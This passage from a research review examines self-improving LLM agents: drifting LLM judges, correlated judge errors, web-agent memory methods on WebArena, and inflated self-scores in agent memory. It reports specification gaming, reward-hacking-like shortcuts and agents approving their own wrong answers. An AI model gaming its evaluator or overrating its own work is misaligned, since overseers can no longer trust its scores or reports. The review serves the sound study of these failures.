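*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a production case that seems to be of this second kind. An automatic edit to an agent's prompt adopted the judge's favourite vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's defect reports became no more precise. Wahi points out that the stored edit affects every later task, and so do inflated scores that an agent saves in its long-term memory.

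### What newer systems show

Later studies report many rising scores, but they seldom include the blind human ratings of every draft that made the essay experiment informative. *MaRGen* (2025) describes agents that write market research reports. The reviewing agent gave a perfect 10 for clarity and layout after at most four rounds. The developers suspected it might be raising its scores merely because it expected each revision to be better, so they asked a language model to compare two versions of a report without telling it which was later. It still consistently preferred the later one. People who took a brief look agreed.

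The loop probably did improve those reports. The first drafts left out important findings, so the reviewer had real faults to point out. That fits the essay experiment, where the readers found some improvement in the first rewrite and little or none afterwards.

*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) partly compares using one model as both writer and editor with using two. When Gemma2 2B, a small model, filled both roles, the editor's average score rose from 74% to 91% over five rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B as the editor, the score rose more and ended at 89%. In later rounds, the editor's prompt identified the text as a revision. The rise with a different model as editor is further reason to doubt that shared weights are the main cause, but the editors' scores can't show how much of the rise was real improvement.

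In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulated conference with LLM reviewers, the average score of rejected papers rose after revision from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by human authors and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by language models. These papers were revised because they had scored badly, so, as with the re-run ALFWorld tasks, their average would tend to rise on a second review even if the text stayed the same.

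More recent evidence on specification gaming points the same way as the 2024 result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight environments, and all of them gamed the task at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, training for reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced gaming substantially but didn't end it. Giving the model a way to abandon the task didn't end it either. The study measures how often models game a task in the first place, so it doesn't show how much reflecting on a visible reward increases gaming in current models.

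### Fresh sessions and hidden scores

The simplest remedy for a drifting judge is to start a new session for each review. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 both produced and reviewed the material. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that match a planted error.

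| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

The fresh session was no better than a single review in the original session, within the range of chance. It was clearly better than a second review there. So the danger seems to lie in repeated review within one conversation, as in the essay loop. (Song couldn't check the records of these reviews against the model's original output, and left out one set that looked especially doubtful.)

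A judge without any history can still judge poorly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models score scientific manuscripts from text alone. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Both models gave every group of manuscripts between 7.0 and 7.2. Scores that close together would be useless for deciding when a paper is good enough.

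Showing a judge an earlier score can bias its new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included a note saying that the text was a revision and giving a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. The note led seven of the eight models to give lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a test on one model and task, neither a warning to ignore the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

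In a retry loop, such a judge would tend to reject a draft because it had rejected the last one, even if the author had fixed the problem. This bias works against the inflation that Pan and colleagues found. In their setup, the dialogue also included the judge's earlier, lower scores, which should have held the later ones down. Something else in the dialogue must have outweighed them, perhaps signs that the author had followed all of the judge's feedback.

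A judge that doesn't see the history still needs to see the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised answers that had to satisfy explicit constraints, using feedback from a judge that saw only the answer. The initial answers met 84% of the constraints.

| Feedback to the model | Constraints met after revision |
|---|---|
| Criticism from a judge that couldn't see the task | 70% |
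| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A correct list of the constraints it had missed | 90% |

The damage grew with each round. It was nearly as large when the judge was given the user's request but not the constraints, which can easily happen if the constraints are in a system prompt that the judge doesn't receive. A judge needs the task and the current draft, but not the earlier drafts and scores.

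### A different model as the judge

Using a different model as the judge helps only partly, because different models often accept the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on programming problems with hidden unit tests. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. When two larger models also had to approve, the share fell to 16.4%, which is still 2.4 times what would get through if the judges made their mistakes independently.

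Choosing the draft that a judge rates highest can also inflate its ratings without any dialogue. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each problem and pick among them. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen program from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the hidden tests only rose from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family reduced the gap but didn't close it.

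*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from OpenAI and Google to the earlier experiment with planted errors. A fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors against 82, a difference that could be chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is better at reviewing this material, rather than because it is a different model.

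Zhou found it more effective to make the judge write its own answer before assessing the candidate's. The test used school maths problems, answered by a version of Qwen3-4B trained to satisfy its own judging prompt. As the judge, the original model accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute them, but only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first. It could see the candidate's answer in both cases.

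A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method therefore needs a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

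Sometimes the fault is in the instructions that both roles follow. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) planted loopholes in the criteria for writing and coding tasks, and models exploited them 50% to 70% of the time. In the proposed remedy, the model produces an answer, criticises it and then rewrites the criteria. This typically reduced the problem by more than 90%. It works on loopholes that a model can recognise once it has used them. It also gives the agent control over the standard it will be judged by, so someone else should approve the new criteria.

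Developers still need human ratings to check any of these judges, and the ratings have to cover more than the cases used to set the judge up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small subset. On the full set of 54 code repositories, it agreed 51.9% of the time. These checks matter even more for essays, which have no single right answer that a judge could write down first. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead, but hasn't tested the idea.

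## Web agents that store lessons from graded tasks

Two well-known methods let web agents use what they learn from one task in later ones. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from attempts that an LLM judge considers successful, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures.

Both methods were tested on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites set up for testing. The sites include an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map. A task may ask the agent to find information, open a particular page or change something on a site. WebArena applies a fixed check to the agent's answer, the final web address or the content of the page. These grades determine the agent's published score, but the agent never receives them, and an LLM judge decides what enters its memory.

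### Workflows from successful attempts

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent work through the tasks one at a time. After each attempt, the judge decided whether the agent had succeeded. If so, a language model extracted workflows, short routines for common sub-tasks, and added them to the prompt for later tasks on the same site. The agent kept nothing from attempts the judge rejected.

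A workflow has a goal and a list of steps. Each step describes the page, the reason for acting and the action. The model replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a general term like "product name" so that the workflow fits other tasks. On the map site, the agent first stored a workflow for finding a place by its name, and later extended it to look up the place's zip code.

With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that used no human-written routines. The earlier agent received more information about each page. Given the same information as the new agent, it scored 15.0%, though its results on the individual sites imply about 18%.

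WebArena creates several tasks from each template, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve another. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only one task per template. The agent with workflows still scored 33.2%, against 20.5% for the agent without them.

In this design, the agent misses a useful routine after a false negative and stores a faulty one after a false positive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect attempts can produce incorrect workflows that make the agent worse. They saw a possible sign of this on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites. The agent got 45.1% of steps right with workflows from human-annotated examples and 43.6% with workflows from its own attempts. On subjects that the human examples didn't cover, its own workflows worked better (35.5% against 32.6%). None of these experiments varied the judge's accuracy.

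### Lessons from failures too

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, argued that discarding failures wastes information. Their agent handles each task as follows:

1. A program finds the most similar past task in the memory bank and puts its lessons into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task in up to 30 steps.
3. The same language model, now prompted as a judge, reads the request, the trajectory, the final page and the agent's answer. It labels the attempt a success or a failure.
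4. The model writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains why the attempt worked, and after a failure it explains what went wrong and how to prevent it.
5. The program adds the lessons to the bank. It never merges or deletes any.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The instructions forbid mentioning specific websites or requests, so that the advice will apply elsewhere. In one example, an agent without memory looked only at a shop's "Recent Orders" table and gave the wrong date for a customer's first purchase. With a stored lesson about checking the full history, the agent found the right date.

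Ouyang and colleagues compared the methods on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site because of technical problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank gained 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points. Agent Workflow Memory gained far less in this comparison than in its own paper, and with Claude it scored slightly below the agent without memory. ReasoningBank also helped with software bugs on SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

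To test whether agents benefit from storing lessons from failures, Ouyang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks. The agent completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a gain of six tasks over successes alone. When they added failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, which has no separate instructions for learning from a failure, its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

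### How accurate the judge has to be

On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with WebArena's grades 72.7% of the time. The agent failed 50% to 61% of these tasks, depending on whether it had memory, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right equally often. At 72.7% agreement, about 51 of 187 attempts would get the wrong verdict. Each attempt can produce up to three lessons, so about 150 lessons could enter the bank explaining an outcome that didn't happen.

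Ouyang and colleagues tested how much grading errors matter by replacing the judge with simulated judges whose accuracy ranged from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%. To simulate a judge that is 90% accurate, they flipped a random 10% of WebArena's grades. The agent did best with perfect grades, but its scores were similar for accuracies from 70% to 90%. The researchers concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to the judge's errors.

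Random flips probably harm the agent less than a real judge's mistakes would. If a flip produces a bad lesson about sorting products, the next sorting task will probably get a correct verdict and a better lesson. A real judge that misgrades one sorting task may make the same mistake on the next. Because ReasoningBank retrieves lessons by similarity, the agent would then retrieve the resulting bad lessons on later sorting tasks. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the judge tends to accept bad attempts or reject good ones.

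An extension of the method depends less on verdicts. The agent attempts each task five times, and the model writes lessons by comparing the attempts. This raised the scores in the table by a further 2.4 to 3.0 points.

### Three runs with true grades

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested both methods at Salesforce in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They found the LLM judge noisy and replaced it with the benchmarks' own grades, so the agents had better information about their successes and failures than they would in real use.

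Ye and colleagues mainly used GPT-5-mini and a newer harness (the code and prompts around the model). They ran each setting three times on WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 usable tasks in customer-management software). They also shuffled the tasks of the first two benchmarks into two random orders. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

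| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
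| SCUBA, default | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena. If memory had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, so there may well be a small benefit. The effect varied by site in the first three runs, with a gain of 7.0 points on the shop and a loss of 4.6 on the map.

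Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods help weak agents more than strong ones. Their results with other models only partly fit this. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, completed 40.6% of the tasks without memory, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original experiments, but gained nothing from ReasoningBank (40.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.0 points, from 49.0% to 51.0%, compared with 7.2 in the original paper. Leaving out the map tasks, as Ouyang and colleagues did, hardly changes the 2.0-point gain. The harness or luck may explain more of the difference than the strength of the model.

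### How much the results vary

An agent that learns as it goes should be less predictable than one that doesn't, because a chance success or failure early on changes the lessons it can use later. Ye and colleagues checked this by calculating the standard deviation over three runs for two methods in 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases. On the GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

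Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so some of the 17 increases may be due to chance. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 10 of 12 comparisons. If memory had no effect on spread, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 26. Agent Workflow Memory had seven increases, three decreases and two ties, which could easily be chance. With two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons, so memory may amplify randomness with some models and not others.

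Results vary a lot even without memory. Over three runs, the agent completed 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once but only 43.3% every time. For the 22% of tasks it completed in some runs but not all, whether an attempt would have produced a lesson about success or failure depended on chance.

This variation also weakens the test of simulated judges. In six runs of ReasoningBank on the same 187 shopping tasks, all with true grades, the best and worst scores differed by 8.0 points, or 15 tasks. Ye and colleagues used a different model, but if the spread is even roughly similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one run per accuracy level could easily miss a loss of several points.

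### Why task order matters

In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower on average than the agent without memory on WebArena. A loss this large is unlikely to be due to chance. ReasoningBank completed 45.7% and 46.3% of the GitLab tasks, compared with 53.9% without memory, a much larger difference than the usual spread between runs.

The default order tends to put easy tasks first. In two of the task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. The benchmark's creators may have written the easy tasks first. An agent that follows this order can fill its memory with sound lessons before it reaches the hard tasks, but users won't send their requests in order of difficulty.

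A shuffled order could make memory less useful, but the agent would score lower than it does without memory only if some of the stored material were harmful. The effect depends on the benchmark and the model. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the no-memory agent in all three orders. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored only 1.0 point below the no-memory agent in the one shuffled order tested.

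Ye and colleagues used one baseline for all three task orders, since an agent without memory does each task independently. But some tasks change a website's content, so the comparison may be unfair if the sites weren't reset between tasks. The order could then affect even an agent without memory.

### From a grade to a wrong lesson

Ye and colleagues read part of the memory that ReasoningBank had built up and traced three lessons back to the grades that produced them.

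In the first, a user asked how much they had spent at the One Stop Market shop on 19 April 2023. The agent went through all 37 orders, found none on that date and answered $0.00. WebArena's check splits the answer into units of text and requires one of them to be "0". It treats "0.00" as a single, different unit, so it rejected the correct answer.

The model then had to explain a failure that hadn't happened, so it reasoned that the missing orders might be elsewhere and stored advice to look for other accounts, email addresses, loyalty profiles and third-party shops. An agent that follows this lesson will keep searching after it already has the correct result.

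The second case began with a request for "something that could alleviate" jaw bruxism (grinding or clenching the teeth). In WebArena, the correct response was to find a mouth guard on the shopping site. The agent treated the request as a medical question and gave general advice after one step, without browsing. The agent failed because the check looked for the words "jaw bruxism" and "mouth guard" on the final page.

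The check correctly marked the attempt as a failure, but its result didn't include the intended task. The model still treated the task as a medical question and attributed the failure to overly general advice. It stored a lesson about asking for symptoms, medications and dental history before suggesting treatment, which would be sensible in a clinic but doesn't help an agent find products. The rule against naming websites can't have helped either, since it made the model leave out the key detail that the agent was on a shopping site.

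In the third case, the agent had to check whether Duquesne University in Pittsburgh is within an hour's drive of the airport. The map's directions page didn't load properly, so the agent took the two sets of coordinates from the web address. It used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, and got 21.7 km. It then added 30% to allow for the roads, estimated a drive of about 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes. The check looked for "yes" and passed the answer.

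Ye and colleagues compare this to reward hacking because the agent earned the reward in an unintended way. The answer was reasonable, since an estimate of 20 to 40 minutes is enough to tell whether a drive takes less than an hour. The agent also openly explained how it had reached the answer.

The harm came from the lesson, which recommended the method as a "reliable fallback" whenever directions fail to load. The agent then retrieved it for other questions about travel time, where a rough estimate may not be good enough. Across runs, the earlier a lesson mentioning the formula entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it later. Such lessons seemed to appear by chance, which may partly explain why the map results varied so much. With ReasoningBank, the standard deviation on the map tasks was three times as high as without memory.

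### Errors in WebArena's own checks

The rejected "$0.00" is an extreme example of the exact-match problem described earlier. Other work suggests that WebArena often rejects correct attempts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 23 attempts that WebArena had marked as failures and found that five (21.7%) were acceptable. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a forum, that recommended a single book.

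If that share applied to the GPT-5-mini agent without memory, about 80 of its 367 failures on WebArena would actually be successes. The check would then have a false-negative rate of about 15%, assuming that every attempt it passed was correct. But the share comes from only 23 attempts, so the number of successes marked as failures could be anywhere from about 35 to 155. ReasoningBank can store up to three lessons from each of these attempts about a mistake the agent didn't make.

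*WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Bredeson and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The researchers corrected checks that didn't match their tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions, and replaced text search with a comparison that accounts for data type. These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent they evaluated, though that figure could mean percentage points or a share of the errors.

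In the corrected benchmark, an agent has to return its answer in fixed fields, and a program converts dates, amounts of money and other common types to a standard form before comparing them, so it should treat $0.00 and 0 as the same amount. ServiceNow's release documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, also describes a false positive in the original benchmark. An agent asked to retrieve data could pass by opening the right page without reporting the data. The new version requires the agent to state whether it was retrieving something, changing something or only navigating.

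The audit removed all LLM judges from the grading. Human reviewers can still find the errors that remain. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers check every failed attempt on a version of the benchmark. They change a failure to a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements, and they don't accept a claim supported only by the agent's own memory. They keep the original score beside the corrected one.

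### Giving the model more information

Besides the three traced lessons, Ye and colleagues found a lot of advice that couldn't work in the test. Many lessons recommended using an API, an interface that lets programs request data directly, but the agent could only use a browser. Others recommended asking the user for confirmation, but there was no user to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out. ReasoningBank's instructions for writing lessons don't explain these limits.

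They tried three additions to the information the model received when it wrote lessons:

- **Rubrics:** the rules of the check and the result for each one, such as a required product name missing from the answer.
- **Environment errors:** a record of actions that had failed, such as typing into a box no longer on the page.
- **Clearer instructions:** a request for practical knowledge about using the site, and a ban on lessons about APIs, outside websites or asking the user.

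Each addition helped a little in the first shuffled order, and all three together raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%. In the second shuffled order they added 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. The score in the default order stayed about the same. In both shuffled orders, the agent still scored below the 54.8% it achieved without memory.

Across the two shuffled orders, the additions recovered about 44% of the loss measured against the agent without memory. Ye and colleagues report 31%, apparently because they measured the loss from ReasoningBank's higher score in the default order.

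Unlike the other two additions, the rubrics wouldn't be available in real use, because they reveal part of the answer key. The agent didn't see the rubrics during a task, but the model that wrote its lessons did. Even with this advantage, the lessons did more harm than good in the shuffled orders.

### What evaluator errors explain

Ye and colleagues didn't use an LLM judge, so a judge can't have caused the losses they measured. Errors in WebArena's checks may have caused them, but these errors can't explain the effect of task order by themselves, because each task has the same check in every order. They can contribute to that effect if a false lesson does more damage when it enters memory early.

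Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, so a wrongly rejected answer can deprive it of a workflow but can't create a false one. It still lost 5.7 and 5.0 points in the two shuffled orders on WebArena, slightly more than ReasoningBank. False lessons about imaginary failures can't explain those losses. They may still have hurt ReasoningBank, but something else must have affected both methods.

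Perhaps memory distracts the agent even when its content is accurate. Agent Workflow Memory puts every stored workflow into the prompt, whether or not it fits the task. Ouyang and colleagues found that more material could hurt ReasoningBank too. On the shopping tasks, its score fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four.

Ambiguity is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, because clarifying the tasks and the environment recovered some of the loss. But these additions didn't test ambiguity alone, since a rubric that clarifies a request can also reveal that the check rejected an answer only because of its format. Ye and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, and they attribute the remaining loss to causes they haven't identified.

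Another possible cause is turning attempts into advice. On SCUBA, Ye and colleagues also tested Synapse, an older method that shows the agent past attempts as they happened, without explanations or general rules. It completed 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% for the agent without memory. Synapse's lead over ReasoningBank is only about six tasks, and Ye and colleagues tested Synapse only in the default order.

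Shuffling the audited tasks of *WebArena Verified* would show how much of the loss remains when the checks and instructions are sound. Ye and colleagues similarly recommend testing any new method first on clearly specified tasks, then on ambiguous ones to estimate how badly it could perform in practice.

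## Agents that score their own memories

ReasoningBank turns each attempt into written lessons. Other agents store the attempt itself with a score, which later indicates whether to copy or avoid it. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent. Its memory holds past tasks, the plan it used for each, and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves similar cases and uses them to write a plan.

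Memento's reward is supposed to come from the environment. Without it, the agent has to grade its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, called the "Echo Gap", in which an agent overrates some of its mistakes, stores them with inflated scores and later treats them as good examples. These scores stay in memory, unlike those in the essay loop, which drifted within one conversation.

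### Overrated mistakes

Each episode in memory has a stored score r and a true value U, which is 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. The bias is the difference between them:

b = r − U.

A wrong answer with a score of 0.8 therefore has a bias of 0.8. The Echo Gap has two conditions:

- Wrong episodes have a positive bias on average.
- Among wrong episodes, those with the largest bias influence later tasks the most.

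Almost any agent meets the first condition. Scores don't go below 0, so a grader that sometimes accepts a wrong answer overrates wrong answers on average. What matters is how often it does so. With pass/fail grades, this is the false-positive rate, which Asadolahi and colleagues call leniency. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (The researchers didn't check correctness in the same way for every model, so these figures aren't a ranking.)

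Another count in the paper suggests that Haiku accepted wrong answers at a higher rate. In a memory of 300 answers, it accepted 144, of which only 15 were right. It therefore accepted 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, or at least 45%. The two figures may come from different sets of answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, most of the questions were too hard for the model, and few of the answers it approved were worth copying.

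The second condition holds almost automatically if the agent retrieves high-scoring episodes first. A wrong episode's bias equals its score, so the agent retrieves the most overrated mistakes most often.

### How inflated scores affect later tasks

Asadolahi and colleagues distinguish two channels of harm. In the retrieval channel, the agent ranks episodes by score, so it retrieves those with inflated scores more often.

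Suppose a memory contains W wrong episodes and R right ones. The right ones score 1, and the wrong ones score b when they should score 0. The chance of retrieving an episode with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is a "temperature". The lower the temperature, the more strongly the agent prefers high scores. The wrong episodes' share of retrievals is then

W·e^(b/T) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)).

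Suppose an agent's memory holds 20 wrong and 80 right episodes, with an inflation b of 0.8 and a temperature T of 0.5. Without inflation, each wrong episode has a weight of 1 and each right one a weight of 7.39, so the wrong episodes' share of the total weight is 20/611, or 3.3%. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong episode to 4.95 and their share to 99/690, or 14.4%, which is 4.4 times as large. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that this factor can't exceed e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here.

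The factor alone can be misleading. At a temperature of 0.1 it rises to about 2,900, but the wrong episodes' share after inflation is only 3.3%, because the agent would almost never have retrieved them with honest scores. In this model the share can't exceed 20%, which is what the agent would get if it ignored scores, so inflation can at most cancel the benefit of ranking by score.

That limit depends on every right episode scoring 1, and real scores can be less helpful. In one memory of 50 factual answers, the scores correlated slightly negatively with correctness (−0.08). None of the ten highest-scoring answers was right, although a perfect ranking would have put four right ones there.

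The trust channel can do harm even when retrieval doesn't use the score. A Memento-style agent retrieves episodes by similarity, but its planner still has access to each episode's success or failure label. If the planner gives a success twice as much weight as a failure, a wrong episode labeled "success" has twice the influence it should have. The proof for this channel assumes that the agent gives more weight to high-scoring episodes, which has to be measured in real agents.

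### Asking another model to grade the memory

Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because a right episode and a wrong one with the same score will still have equal scores afterwards. Telling them apart requires new information about each episode.

Even a more capable model, the obvious choice for checking an agent's memories, may share the agent's errors. For example, if the agent has stored the wrong date for a battle because the error appears on many websites, the stronger model may have learned the same date and approve it, despite doing better on other questions.

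Asadolahi and colleagues therefore set two requirements for a verifier, the second source of scores. Its scores must correlate with the truth, and its errors must not resemble the agent's bias. They tested several verifiers on Haiku's memory, letting each lower scores but not raise them. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Verifier | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias | Change in the stored scores' correlation with the truth |
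|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

Combining the GPT models didn't help much. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Checking answers against retrieved evidence worked far better. Of the 144 answers Haiku had accepted, this correction lowered the scores of 123, all of which were wrong. The 21 scores it left unchanged belonged to 15 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Choosing 123 answers at random would have lowered the scores of about 13 of the 15 right ones.

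However, the test doesn't separate shared errors from a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.4's errors resembled Haiku's, but its scores also corresponded poorly to the truth. A model without a search tool often can't verify an obscure fact, whereas looking the fact up is close to having an answer key.

### Whether independent errors are necessary

Asadolahi and colleagues say they have proved that inflation can be corrected only if errors are independent. Their proof covers one kind of correction, in which the program moves each stored score part of the way towards the verifier's score. They measure success by how much the variance of the bias falls.

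A simple case shows how much independence this requires. If the verifier's errors vary as much as the agent's bias, the best correction is to average the two scores. When the correlation between the errors is ρ, the share of the variance that remains is

(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging removes about 48% of the variance when the correlation between errors is 0.05, and would still remove about 35% at GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.31.

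The proof guarantees harm only if the verifier's error rises, on average, by at least as much as the agent's bias. With a correlation of 0.31, the verifier's errors would have to vary more than three times as much as the agent's. A verifier that repeats only part of the agent's bias can therefore still help, so the necessary condition is much weaker than near-independence.

The correlation can also make two graders look more alike than they are, because both errors are measured from the same true value. Suppose half of all answers are right and two graders each misjudge a random 20%, independently of each other. The correlation between their errors, as defined here, would still be 0.2. (On Haiku's memory this effect should be small, since so few answers were right.)

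A method that only lowers the scores of suspicious episodes has to meet a different condition. If lowering a wrong episode's score brings a gain g and lowering a correct one's score brings a loss h, the method helps when the share of flagged episodes that are wrong is above h/(g + h). If g and h are equal, more than half of the flagged episodes must be wrong.

### How often LLM judges share errors

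Other researchers have measured how much the errors of LLM judges overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

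independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had reported that more accurate models share more of their errors.

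A low correlation doesn't make a weak judge a good checker. We can use the averages from Hossain and colleagues to estimate roughly what would happen if a second judge reviewed a frontier judge's choices.

| Second judge | Wrong choices it would catch | Right choices it would dispute | Share of its objections that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 40% | 4% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 33% | 13% |

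The open-weight judge catches more mistakes because its errors are more independent, but most of its objections are wrong. Lowering a memory's score after every objection would do more harm than good unless the benefit of a correct objection was nearly seven times the harm of a wrong one.

Correlated judges can still be useful together. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge set-ups was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of its members.

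Using a checker from a different model family can also help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models from another family were generally better at checking answers than the model that had written them. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The gains were largest in maths and logic, where a checker can work through the solution. That may be why changing the model helped so little with Haiku's factual answers, which reasoning alone can't confirm.

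### Correcting a database agent's memory

Asadolahi and colleagues tested their remedy on BIRD, a set of questions about real databases. The agent has to translate each question into SQL, a language for querying databases. A query counts as right if it returns the same result as a reference query. For each of 1,534 questions, the agent followed these steps:

1. A program retrieves the four most similar past episodes, without using their scores.
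2. A model reads them, including their success or failure labels, and writes a plan.
3. The same model turns the plan into a query.
4. The same model grades the query without seeing the reference.
5. The program adds the episode and its grade to memory.

The grader accepted 90% of right queries, but also 76% of wrong ones. About 42% of the episodes it labelled as successes were wrong.

The correction method, LUCID (Leniency-corrected Utility Calibration via Independent Debiasing), changes a stored label from success to failure if it finds one of these signs:

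- The query produces an error, runs out of time or gives different results when run twice.
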